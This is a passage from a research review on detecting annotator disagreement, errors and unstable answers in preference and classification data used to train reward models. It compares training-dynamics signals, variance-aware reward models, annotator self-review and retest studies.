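But some of the correlation comes from bad labels. Anand and colleagues also trained DisCo, a model that predicts an annotator's label from the post and the annotator's identity. On posts where the first model's confidence was below 0.5, DisCo was more confident about the minority's labels than about the majority's. These posts were hard to learn at least partly because aggregation discarded the labels that fitted them best. The minority may have held a different but reasonable view, or the majority may have been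 wrong. Anand and colleagues print examples chosen because DisCo was very confident about the minority label, and these look to them like majority errors. One is a homophobic insult with the aggregated label "supportive".

DisCo's predictions for the same post are better evidence of differing views. In the two datasets with only two possible labels, it confidently predicted opposite labels for different annotators on a notable minority of the disputed posts. On Measuring Hate Speech, it confidently predicted more than one label for only about 12 per cent of disputed posts. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the dataset having just 17 labels per annotator, too few to learn anyone's perspective.

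With individual labels, the correlations between confidence and agreement rose to 0.46, 0.44 and 0.51, in the order of the table. These aren't quite comparable with the earlier correlations, because each post now has one confidence value per annotator. Minority labels tend to have low confidence and exist only on disputed posts, which by itself strengthens the correlation.

These correlations all use confidence. Anand and colleagues plot variability but don't correlate it with annotator agreement, so their results support auditing for misranked pairs more than auditing for wavering.

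Results on images vary more. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) trained several networks to recognize facial expressions from a single label per photograph. Their combined uncertainty identified test photographs with high annotator disagreement at an AUROC of 0.897, almost as good as the 0.910 of a method trained on the full distribution of votes. On two other image collections, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement, and concludes that uncertainty largely doesn't track ambiguity. So a model trained without split votes can sometimes find the disputed items, but its success depends heavily on the task.

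### Preference pairs, where a small margin finds little

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues ran the corresponding test on preference data. They trained Llama 3 8B reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, then scored about 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They used the absolute difference between the two responses' rewards to identify strongly disputed pairs, treating a small difference as a sign of disagreement. A pair was strongly disputed if each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. They also tested two large published reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, and three models that predict a distribution of rewards instead of a single number.

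| Reward model | Labels used in training | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Aggregated | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry | Every annotator's | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Regression on scores | Aggregated | – | 0.488 |
| Regression on scores | Every annotator's | – | 0.481 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Its developers' own data | 0.494 | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | Its developers' own data | 0.400 | – |
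| Mean and variance | Every annotator's, winners only | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance | Every annotator's, with ties and strengths | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five scores | Every annotator's | – | 0.648 |

All the models that give a single reward scored below 0.5. The MultiPref test set has fewer than 100 strongly disputed pairs, so the standard error is about 0.04 and most of these scores are indistinguishable from guessing. Nemotron's 0.400 is clearly worse than guessing, which means its margins tended to be larger on the strongly disputed pairs than on the others.

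Ties probably explain much of this. Zhang and colleagues report that the regression model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 labels had an average reward margin of 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 where they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 where most called a tie. An auditor who starts with the smallest margins will therefore come to the ties first. Disputed pairs have smaller margins than pairs with an agreed winner, but the ties in the rest of the data can cancel out that advantage.

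Training on every annotator's vote did not help separate disputed pairs from the rest, because it made the Bradley-Terry model less certain about both. On MultiPref, the model's average probability for the response it favored fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs with an agreed winner, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties.

### Rewards with a spread

The mean-and-variance model gives each response two numbers, an average reward μ and a variance σ². It treats an annotator's reaction to the response as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. An annotator's preference between A and B then depends on the difference between two draws, which is also normal:

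$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

An annotator who likes one of two similar responses will usually like the other, and the correlation ρ accounts for this. During training, the researchers set ρ in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

Fixed cutoffs turn the difference into a label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference for A, anything above that is a significant preference for A, and the same cutoffs apply in the other direction for B. Two invented pairs, both with equal average rewards for A and B, show what the variance adds:

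| Standard deviation of the difference | B significantly | B slightly | Tie | A slightly | A significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 11% | 79% | 11% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

A Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs a margin of zero. Here the top row describes people who hardly care, and the bottom row describes two camps, many of whose members feel strongly. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares of the five labels match the annotators' actual votes as closely as possible. To find disputed pairs, Zhang and colleagues then compute

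$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

and treat low values as suspicious. They chose the weight λ using 500 further pairs whose votes they knew.

This method needs several annotators per pair who could declare ties and say how strong their preferences were. If the data record only who won each vote, the model has to learn from

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

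where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 0.2 with a spread of 0.4 gives the same probability, 69 per cent, as a difference of 1 with a spread of 2. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation in the dataset by the same constant leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so winners alone can't determine either. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a version trained on winners only had AUROCs of 0.549 and 0.573, and it was also much worse at predicting which response annotators preferred.

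Fang and colleagues solve the mathematical problem with two more labels for each response, which record whether it clears a low bar τ₁ and a high bar τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of clearing each bar, and z₁ and z₂ the corresponding points on the normal curve, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that exceeds the lower threshold 84 per cent of the time and the higher one 16 per cent of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69 and 31 per cent, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

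In Fang and colleagues' experiments on real data, however, the extra labels came from another reward model or an AI judge, not from people. Adding them improved the model's accuracy on standard benchmarks, in one case to 82.1 per cent, compared with 71.7 per cent for a Bradley-Terry model. The researchers did not test whether the resulting variances are higher for pairs where annotators disagree.

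The best detector that Zhang and colleagues tested predicts how annotators would distribute their scores from 1 to 5, and flags a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely. Its AUROC of 0.648 is better than guessing, but modest in practice. About 15 per cent of all pairs in HelpSteer2 are strongly disputed. If the detector's scores followed normal curves of equal width for disputed and other pairs, then among the 10 per cent of pairs with the highest scores, about 30 per cent would be strongly disputed and the rest would be false alarms.

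Zhang and colleagues also used this detector on WildBench, a benchmark of prompts from real users. They read the 50 prompts whose responses the detector rated most divisive and found that 21 involved one model complying and another refusing, while eight were underspecified. The highest-rated prompts may contain a useful share of disputes about what a model should be willing to do. But no annotators voted on these responses, so we don't know how many would divide people.

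*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a newer design that can predict rewards with several peaks instead of a single normal curve. Its predictions had multiple peaks more often on items where the annotators' repeated ratings diverged. When annotators split into two camps, a distribution with two peaks fits better than a wide normal curve, which puts most people in the middle.

An auditor with several graded votes per pair already knows which of those pairs are disputed. All of these models are therefore useful to an auditor only for extending that knowledge to other pairs, for example from a few thousand pairs with several votes each to a much larger dataset with one vote per pair.

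### Why the two results differ

The results on offensive posts and on preference pairs come from experiments that differ in several ways at once:

| What differs | Offensive posts | Preference pairs | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Classify one text | Compare two responses | Yes, with some confounding |
| Signal | Average over five epochs | Margin of the finished model | Not on preference pairs |
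| Items scored | Training examples | Held-out pairs | Not on preference pairs |
| Role of the label | Signal is the probability on the recorded label | Signal ignores the recorded label | Not on preference pairs |

The best evidence on finding annotator disagreement comes from Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They trained two small language models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, to predict the share of annotators who would choose a given label. A predicted share p gives a predicted vote variance of p(1 − p), which they correlated with the actual variance on held-out items. They did this for hate speech, emotions in online comments, and the HelpSteer2 preferences.

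| Dataset | Correlation, ModernBERT | Correlation, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.426 | 0.554 |
| Negative emotions | 0.487 | 0.530 |
| Positive emotions | 0.277 | 0.336 |
| Ambiguous emotions | 0.249 | 0.289 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.003 | 0.020 |

These models were trained on the vote shares themselves, which is much more information than an auditor usually has, yet they learned nothing useful about disagreement in HelpSteer2. All the items were held out and the signal came from finished models, but neither condition is enough to explain the failure on preference pairs, because the method worked on classification tasks that also met both.

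The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the HelpSteer2 models had 1,250 training examples and the others had 2,000. The HelpSteer2 models also predicted the majority's choice poorly, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of at most 0.58, compared with 0.74 for the best large model. This makes them unlikely to predict how many people will disagree with the majority.

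Disagreement is also plausibly easier to predict in classification than in preference data. Most posts in a typical hate-speech dataset are harmless, and annotators disagree mainly about those with some sign of hostility, so a model that estimates hostility will also predict disagreement. Preference pairs offer no such shortcut, because either response can come first and annotators can split 60 to 40 over length, politeness, accuracy or religion.

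Which pairs an audit flags can depend on whether its measure uses the annotators' label. Suppose a held-out pair has a margin of −2, so the model strongly favors the response that the annotators rejected. Ranking by confidence in the label would put the pair near the top of a list of suspects, but the detection experiment would put it near the bottom because the absolute difference in reward is large. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether near-zero margins indicate disagreement, but not whether misranked pairs do. A signed margin might have done better, since a small panel's majority will often contradict the wider population's preference on a contested pair and seldom on a clear one.

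Averaging over epochs could also help, because it reflects how long a model took to memorize a label. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* lists disagreement across training epochs as future work. It is still a guess that a full training record has an advantage over a final margin on preference pairs.

### When both labels are in the data

A dataset that contains the same pair with opposite labels guarantees persistent misranking. If m is the margin of response A over response B, the rows that prefer A have a margin of m and the rows that prefer B have a margin of −m, so both can't be positive. When a share α of the rows prefer A, the average loss is the same as with a soft label of α, so it is lowest at m = log(α/(1 − α)). If 80 per cent of rows prefer A, the best margin is 1.39 for those rows and −1.39 for the rest. DPO starts with every margin at zero, so as the model learns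 the majority's preference, the margins on the minority's rows must become steadily more negative. Only an even split avoids this, because the best margin is then zero for every row.

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) observed this pattern in *No Preference Left Behind*, using data with a known conflict. They had GPT-3.5 turn questions from an international opinion survey into dialogues, with a response for each possible answer. They built preference pairs for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. The chosen responses followed the country's distribution of opinion, and each rejected response expressed another opinion picked at random. They trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B with DPO and measured margins on test pairs. The margin rose during training when the chosen response expressed the most common opinion, but it was negative and kept falling when the chosen response expressed the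 least common one.

The size of the effect follows from how they built the pairs. Suppose that a share p_i of people hold opinion i and a share p_j hold opinion j, and that every other opinion is equally likely to supply the rejected response. Among the pairs that set these two opinions against each other, the odds that i is the chosen one are p_i to p_j. The best margin is then

$$m_{ij} = \log\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

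If half of a country holds the common opinion and 5 per cent the rare one, the odds are ten to one, and the margins that minimise the loss are 2.3 for the majority and −2.3 for the minority. Yao and colleagues describe the falling margins as a failure of DPO to serve minority preferences. That is a fair criticism of the objective, but the training was correctly minimising the loss.

Disagreement over values is the most encouraging case for an auditor, because it does produce persistently misranked pairs. But when annotators split 80 to 20, only the minority's rows are flagged, because the rows with the majority's label look easy and well learned. An annotator's random mistake on a pair where everyone else agrees would stand out even more. And if the developer has already replaced each panel's votes with a majority label, many of the minority's rows will never reach the training data.

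Yao and colleagues' remedy, Group Distributional Preference Optimization, suggests a way to distinguish a minority view from a labeling mistake. It first trains the model to predict how opinions are distributed, then trains it on preferences with the relevant opinion stated in the input. As a result, people who disagree about whether imports are good for the country don't give contradictory labels for the same input. DisCo does something similar by including the annotator's identity.

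An auditor who knows who labeled each pair could train one model with that information and one without it. If only the model with annotator information ranks a held-out pair correctly, the label probably reflects something stable about the annotator. A careless click should remain hard for both models to predict. The stable trait could still be a taste for short answers rather than a value, so the auditor would have to read the pairs to check. The test also needs many labels from each annotator, as DisCo's difficulty with Measuring Hate Speech illustrates.

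### Asking other language models

An auditor could also check whether several language models disagree, without using the training record. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tried this on classification tasks from 14 political science studies. Thirteen language models and the three researchers independently classified 100 texts from each study, using the same written instructions. If a share p of the models labels a text "yes", their disagreement is 2p(1 − p), which ranges from 0 to 0.5.

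| | Humans unanimous | Humans split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |

The models disagreed roughly three times as much on texts the three people disagreed on. The models' disagreement also predicted disagreement among 165 other participants, who each classified 20 texts from one study. The signal requires no training or human votes, and the result holds across many subjects.

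But much of the disagreement came from unclear instructions. For one study on how officials discuss an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues wrote more precise definitions and repeated the exercise. Agreement among the three people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models also agreed with them more. Clearer definitions would not resolve a disagreement over values, such as one about abortion.

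Language models may also agree with each other where people don't. If AI judges share the secular leaning that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found in language models' responses, they could all pick the secular response to a grieving user and show no disagreement. Nobody seems to have tested a panel of AI judges against human votes on preference pairs that differ in values.

A single AI judge did little to identify disputed pairs in *Diverging Preferences*. On MultiPref, it named a winner for 73.8 per cent of the pairs where annotators diverged and 73.1 per cent of those where they agreed on a winner. It named one for only 42.6 per cent of the agreed ties, so it detected many ties, much as a small margin does. In disputes where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the one that complied 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent.

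Ni and colleagues asked language models with 8 to 671 billion parameters directly to estimate what percentage of annotators would choose a label. On HelpSteer2, the best correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.230, so the predictions explained about 5 per cent of the variation in annotator variance. This correlation is low, but higher than those of the two small models trained on human votes. The best correlation for hate speech was 0.461.

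Some of their other findings could help an auditor choose a method. Asking the model for a percentage almost always gave a better correlation than sampling its own answer ten times and counting, which suggests that inconsistent answers from one AI judge are a poor substitute for human disagreement. Models trained to reason on problems with verifiable answers averaged a correlation of 0.136 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.177 for ordinary models that wrote out their reasoning first. Adding examples of human votes to the prompt usually made the HelpSteer2 predictions worse. Larger models did better on this dataset, and the models tested date from early 2025 or before, so current models may well be more accurate.

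### The test that is still missing

Literature searches found no study that compares confidence, variability or forgetting events during training with individual annotators' votes on preference pairs. The evidence for using these signals to find disagreement therefore comes from classification tasks and from conflicts that researchers planted in synthetic data.

The closest experiment is in *PLC-DPO*, the method that treats labels as correct, reversed or tied. It gives each pair a "tie" weight, which is highest when the pair's margin is close to a running average for the training data. After training a model on UltraFeedback, the researchers calculated this weight for all of MultiPref:

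| Annotators' votes | Pairs | Average tie weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.0811 |
| Divergent | 4,774 | 0.0904 |
| Majority for a tie | 1,274 | 0.0997 |

The average weight is 11 per cent higher for divergent pairs than for unanimous ones. The difference is too large to be due to chance (p < 10⁻¹⁵), but with thousands of pairs in each group, even a weak signal would pass that test. If the p-value comes from the rank test the researchers use elsewhere, it implies an AUROC of at least 0.55. In another of their experiments, with artificial ties inserted into UltraFeedback, a similar difference in average weight corresponded to an AUROC of 0.62.

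This is a little better than the results for ordinary reward models in *Diverging Preferences*, probably because the comparison keeps ties in a separate group. Ties have the highest weight, so the signal still finds indifference more readily than disagreement. Because the signal comes from a finished model, the result doesn't show what a training record would add.

MultiPref has enough public votes for a proper test. A researcher could train on one randomly chosen vote per pair, keep the other three to measure disagreement, and save checkpoints throughout the run. Holding out each part of the data in turn would let a model that had not memorized a pair score it. The researcher could then compare signed margins, absolute margins, variability and forgetting events on the same pairs, with ties counted separately. The unanimous and divergent groups each have over 4,000 pairs, so the standard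 error of the AUROC would be about 0.006, small enough to distinguish 0.52 from chance. Jha notes that few preference datasets keep each annotator's labels, so the test would be harder to repeat elsewhere.

Even a high AUROC would not show what kind of disagreement the signal had found. Some votes split because annotators consistently prefer different answers, and others because annotators would change their own answers if asked again. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that we can isolate the lasting disagreement by subtracting how often annotators contradict themselves from how often they contradict each other, but this requires asking the same people the same questions twice.

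## Telling disagreement from mistakes and unstable answers

When a model can't fit a label, the annotator may have held an unusual view, clicked the wrong button, or had no real opinion about the two responses. Changing the label improves the data if the annotator misclicked, but removes a real view if the annotator meant it. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by asking annotators to review their own labels, asking them the same question twice, and trying to infer the rules they follow.

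### What would the annotator do next?

Barbara Plank coined the term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) for disagreement that is genuine, subjective or due to several plausible answers. Defining each kind of disagreement by what the annotator would do later helps separate human label variation from the others.

A label expresses a valid difference of view if the annotator would stand by it after reading the other annotators' reasons. It is an error if the annotator would take it back because it never expressed their view, as when they misread a response. An annotator without a settled opinion could have given the opposite label on another day, and wouldn't regard either label as a mistake.

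| Check | Valid difference of view | Error | No settled opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question again | Same label | Usually the opposite label | Either label |
| Show the annotator everyone's reasons | Stands by the label | Takes it back | May accept either side |
| Look at similar pairs | Same pattern | Breaks the annotator's usual pattern | No clear pattern |

Suppose that in March an annotator prefers the permissive answer about eating meat, and in April she prefers the strict one. She may have misclicked one of the two times, which makes that label an error. She may have read about slaughterhouses in between and changed her mind, in which case both labels were valid when she gave them. Or she may see merit in both answers and choose based on whichever consideration comes to mind. All three explanations fit the same pair of labels, so a retest shows that her answer changed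 but not why.

Asking the annotator to explain her choice would help, although people often invent reasons afterward. A third judgment and her labels on similar pairs would test her explanation. None of this catches an annotator who misunderstood the instructions, because she will make the same error each time.

### Annotators who review their own labels

The clearest direct test of whether a training record can separate errors from valid disagreement uses sentence inference, not preferences. In *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Each item pairs a short text with a statement, and the annotators decided whether the text makes the statement true, makes it false or leaves it open.

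In the first round, annotators could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, which gave 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations for every item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers count a label as an error if none of the people who gave it approved their own explanation the second time. By this rule, 129 of the 878 different labels (14.7 per cent) were errors. The average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 after the review, so most of the disagreement remained.

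In one item, the text says that a newspaper preprint might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and annotators judged the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called the statement false because the text mentions cents, not dollars. Two others pointed out that the text gives only the lowest price. In the second round, that annotator rejected their own explanation, but two colleagues, half the panel, still accepted it. The researchers nevertheless count the label as an error. Their definition can't distinguish an annotator who noticed their own mistake from one who was persuaded by a colleague.

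Weber-Genzel and colleagues then trained a small language model on all the first-round labels and ranked the labels by how likely they were to be errors, using either low mean confidence or high variability as the sign of an error. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is high when the errors are near the top of the list. A random order scores 14.7. They also tried sorting the labels by how many of the four annotators had given them, and using each signal only to break ties.

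| Signal | Average precision alone | Average precision as a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | – |
| Variability | 22.3 | 50.0 |
| Mean confidence | 22.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4, shown the explanations | 31.3 | 47.4 |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers | 32.5 | 49.8 |
| Number of the four annotators who gave the label | 40.8 | – |
| Approvals from the other annotators | 46.5 | 47.8 |

The training record alone was only slightly better than chance at finding errors. Of the 100 labels with the lowest mean confidence, about 24 were errors. Between 18 and 30 of the top 100 were the only valid label for their item, depending on which training-based signal the researchers used. The rest, roughly half the list, were valid labels on items with several valid answers. But such labels also make up roughly half of the dataset, so low confidence hardly singled out valid disagreement either.

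Counting how many annotators gave a label has an advantage because a label is defined as an error only if everyone who gave it takes it back. Annotators withheld approval from about 11 per cent of their own explanations. One such reversal is enough to make a label an error if only one person gave it, but a label that three people gave requires all three to reverse.

The scores of about 50 suggest that the training record contains information that the votes don't. Counting four annotators leaves many labels tied. A label with one vote could be a slip or an uncommon but sensible reading, and the model's low confidence makes a slip more likely. The training signals had little or no correlation with the human counts, which helps explain why combining them worked. As a tie-breaker, one small model did about as well as 100 extra votes. (With only 129 errors, differences of two or three points between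 tie-breakers mean little.)

An auditor who has only one label per pair can't use this combination and is left with a score in the low twenties. On a dataset like MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, the training record might help an auditor decide whether a single dissenting vote was a mistake. That would need testing, because preference data has no source text that settles which label is correct.

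In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) replaced the annotators with language models. Four open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, wrote explanations for each possible label and then scored whether the explanations made sense. Three of the four wrote an explanation for every label on every item. When the researchers used the scores to find the errors that the human annotators had taken back, only one of 12 model-prompt combinations beat mean confidence, with an average precision of 26.8. An auditor who asks a language model to justify a suspicious label should therefore expect a justification whether or not the label is right.

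Zuo and colleagues also trained two small classifiers to predict how 100 crowdworkers had voted on other items. Removing the labels that annotators had taken back made the predictions less accurate, and the KL divergence between the predicted and real vote shares rose from about 0.17 to 0.25. Some crowdworkers evidently gave the same labels, either because they made the same mistakes or because they didn't see them as mistakes. Removing labels that the language models rejected raised the classifiers' F1 score in all 24 comparisons, but brought the predicted vote shares closer to the real ones in only one.

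### Answers without a settled opinion

Survey respondents sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people's answers barely correlated with their later answers to the same question. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and people often give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Other people form a preference only while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. They may choose A over B and then rate B higher.

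Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to preference data in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Annotators often have to judge unfamiliar or value-laden material, and many interfaces require them to answer, so some of their labels will express no preference. Methods that try to represent everyone's values may therefore be representing noise, and researchers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before deciding how to combine them.

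Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They also discuss the objection that instability can be informative, since someone who chooses A three times in four has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. They agree for preferences people form on the spot, but argue that the same statistics could come from someone with no preference or from someone reacting to the wording.

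Their data show that unstable answers exist, but not how common they are. In PRISM, they looked for near-duplicate exchanges that the same participant had scored, and counted a difference of at least 15 points out of 100 as inconsistent. Of 683 candidates, 136 (20 per cent) were inconsistent. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 55 per cent of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. The figure is probably higher because the check matches only the prompts, and so includes different responses to one prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

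Only 44 of the 136 cases involve exactly the same prompt, response and model. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot.

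Only four of the 44 cases were value-laden, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes. This gives little support to the idea that people lack opinions on contested values in particular. But it isn't strong evidence against that idea either, because the researchers considered the subject when they classified each case. The 44 cases also don't show how often people give the same score again, because the researchers examined only inconsistent scores.

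### Where the 18.6 per cent comes from

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm judgment on 18.6 per cent of prompts. This comes from their own analysis of PluriHarms, a dataset in which about 100 people rated prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. The figure doesn't measure whether people changed their answers, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice.

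Instead, three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, the researchers calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. But a theme can contain both mild and serious requests. Someone who gives questions about privacy law a score of 10 and requests for a stranger's address a score of 90 will have a high ratio, despite having a clear and stable view.

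The researchers then split the raters at the median ratio, so filtering removed half of them. They drew simulated panels of five and recorded whether the majority scored each prompt above 50. Panels of low-ratio raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels of high-ratio raters did so on 11. The 18.6 per cent could mean 17 prompts out of about 91, or all 28 changed verdicts out of about 150. In the second case, filtering out the high-ratio raters changed the verdict on only about 11 per cent of prompts.

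Raters with low ratios also gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes judgments more permissive. But raters with high ratios could equally be people who draw finer distinctions between prompts on the same theme and consider fewer of them harmful. Filtering them out would then remove a point of view along with any noise. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

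The better evidence of unstable ratings in this dataset comes from three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. In 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

### Asking the same person twice

Few studies have repeated preference comparisons with the same people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how chatbots use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. They made the same choice in 74 per cent of the 46 comparisons where they had first called a response "much better" and 59 per cent of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons,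 that difference could easily be chance.

If we ignore ties, 68 per cent is what we would see if each person gave their usual answer 80 per cent of the time:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

Now suppose everyone has the same usual answer for each pair. Two annotators would still disagree on 32 per cent of pairs, and a panel of four would be unanimous on only 41 per cent. *PLC-DPO* counts unanimous votes on 42 per cent of pairs in MultiPref. Unstable answers alone could therefore produce about as many split votes as that dataset contains. This is a rough comparison between different tasks, and ten people are too few to settle the matter, but it shows how much a retest could change how we interpret a split vote.

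The stability of a person's labels varies a great deal between tasks. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person who relabeled news articles by topic largely matched their earlier labels, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80. In Shvets's *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function, then did it again between five weeks and ten months later. The segment boundaries were fairly stable (kappa of 0.47 to 0.73), but the function labels were not (0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had designed the categories. This is only one reader, but it suggests that unstable labels don't have to come from carelessness or unfamiliarity with the task.

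People can also be consistent in their own judgments and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in the opposite order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, but agreement between annotators was low, with an alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity. We would expect this pattern if annotators had lasting differences in judgment. However, they rated similarity rather than preference, and being within one point is a loose standard for consistency on a five-point scale.

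*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that annotators working on sentence inference chose a single label in 83 per cent of responses, even though they could choose several. Much of the variation therefore came from differences between people rather than from individuals being undecided. This is weaker evidence than a retest, because someone can be sure of an answer today and give a different one next month.

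Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, and estimate that this adds only 5 to 10 per cent to the cost. With 20 repeats, the measured consistency of an annotator who gives the same answer 80 per cent of the time has a standard error of about nine percentage points. That is precise enough to identify somebody who answers at random, but it gives almost no information about any particular pair.

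Some information is available without a second session. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, which suggests indecision. Those who reread the text were more likely to agree. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes having an annotator compare three items with one another and checking whether the answers fit a single order.

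### Methods that treat hard pairs as reversed labels

Some training methods assume that a hard pair has a true label and that something reversed it. Gao and colleagues reversed the hardest 40 per cent of labels all at once, without success. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate chance of reversal for each pair. They assume that people first choose according to a shared Bradley-Terry model, and that outside factors such as distraction or tampering then flip some of the choices. If p is the probability of the recorded label under the shared preference and ε is the chance of a flip, the probability of seeing that label is

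$$\tilde{p} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO, trains on this probability instead of p. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.2, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.8. Flipping-Aware DPO reduces the weight to 0.49 when the estimated flip chance is 0.1, and ignores the pair when it is 0.5. When the flip chance is 0.8, the weight is −0.14, so the model learns the opposite of the label.

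This is reasonable if the labels really were flipped, but the labels alone can't show that. If 60 per cent of a large group choose the permissive answer about meat, all of these explanations fit equally well:

| Shared preference for the permissive answer | Chance of a flip | Share of labels for the permissive answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 70% | 25% | 60% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 60% |
| 100% | 40% | 60% |

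In the top row people are divided, and in the bottom row everyone agrees but four labels in ten are wrong. To choose between such explanations, Xu and colleagues use the lengths of the responses, the model's probabilities for them and the size of the margin to estimate the chance that each label was flipped. Their proof that the method recovers the clean preferences assumes that these estimates are accurate. If long responses on moral questions divide people, the method could mistake that division for noise.

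The experiments don't test this possibility. Xu and colleagues removed pairs with similar scores from UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, and then flipped some of the remaining labels. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, a one-billion-parameter model trained with their method ranked 70.8 per cent of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9 per cent for ordinary DPO. Without added flips, the method raised accuracy from 68.2 to 73.1 per cent, but its model's responses won about as often as those of the DPO model. The method can find flips that follow a learnable pattern, but nobody has shown that it leaves a minority's sincere labels alone.

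Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, distinguish mislabeled data from uncertain data. In mislabeled data, every label has the same chance ε of being flipped. In uncertain data, the chance that a label favors the better response is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r^*(y_w) - r^*(y_l)}{\omega}\right)$$

where r* is the true reward and a larger ω means more uncertainty. With ε = 0.1, a tenth of the labels are wrong whether the responses are close or far apart. With ω = 2, 44 per cent are wrong when the true rewards differ by 0.5, but only 12 per cent when they differ by 4. An auditor who finds many suspect labels on pairs with an obvious winner should therefore suspect mistakes, while suspect labels on close pairs fit uncertainty better.

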